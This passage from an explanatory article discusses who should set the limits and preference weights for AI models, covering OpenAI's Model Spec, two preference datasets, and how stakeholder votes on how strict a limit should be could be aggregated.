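The paper acknowledges that whoever sets the floors and weights has a great deal of power, and leaves open who that should be. It adds that developers already exercise this power when they decide who labels their training data.

OpenAI has said that it wants the public to have a part in such decisions. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes the goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". This is a goal rather than a procedure, and under the arrangement announced in October, OpenAI still writes the Spec. Users can shape what a model does within the boundaries, but that doesn't give them a say in where the boundaries are.

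Two of the datasets show what broader input can look like. The choices about food donations came from 19 people who knew the food rescue program through their different roles in it. Each compared 45 pairs of possible recipients. The language model data came from a larger project that covered a much wider range of views, with more than 200,000 judgments from over 3,000 people in five countries. But choosing the better of two responses is a different task from deciding how strictly to limit cyberattacks.

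Asking only users about limits that protect other people is also a mistake. Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights or responsibilities a system's decisions materially affect. For a limit on cyberattacks, that includes hospital patients who have never used an AI model. A developer could ask a sample of all these stakeholders how strict one limit should be and use the median answer, as long as their preferences are single-peaked. If it asks them to choose among packages of limits, the result may be a cycle, so it should decide how to handle one before it sees the answers.
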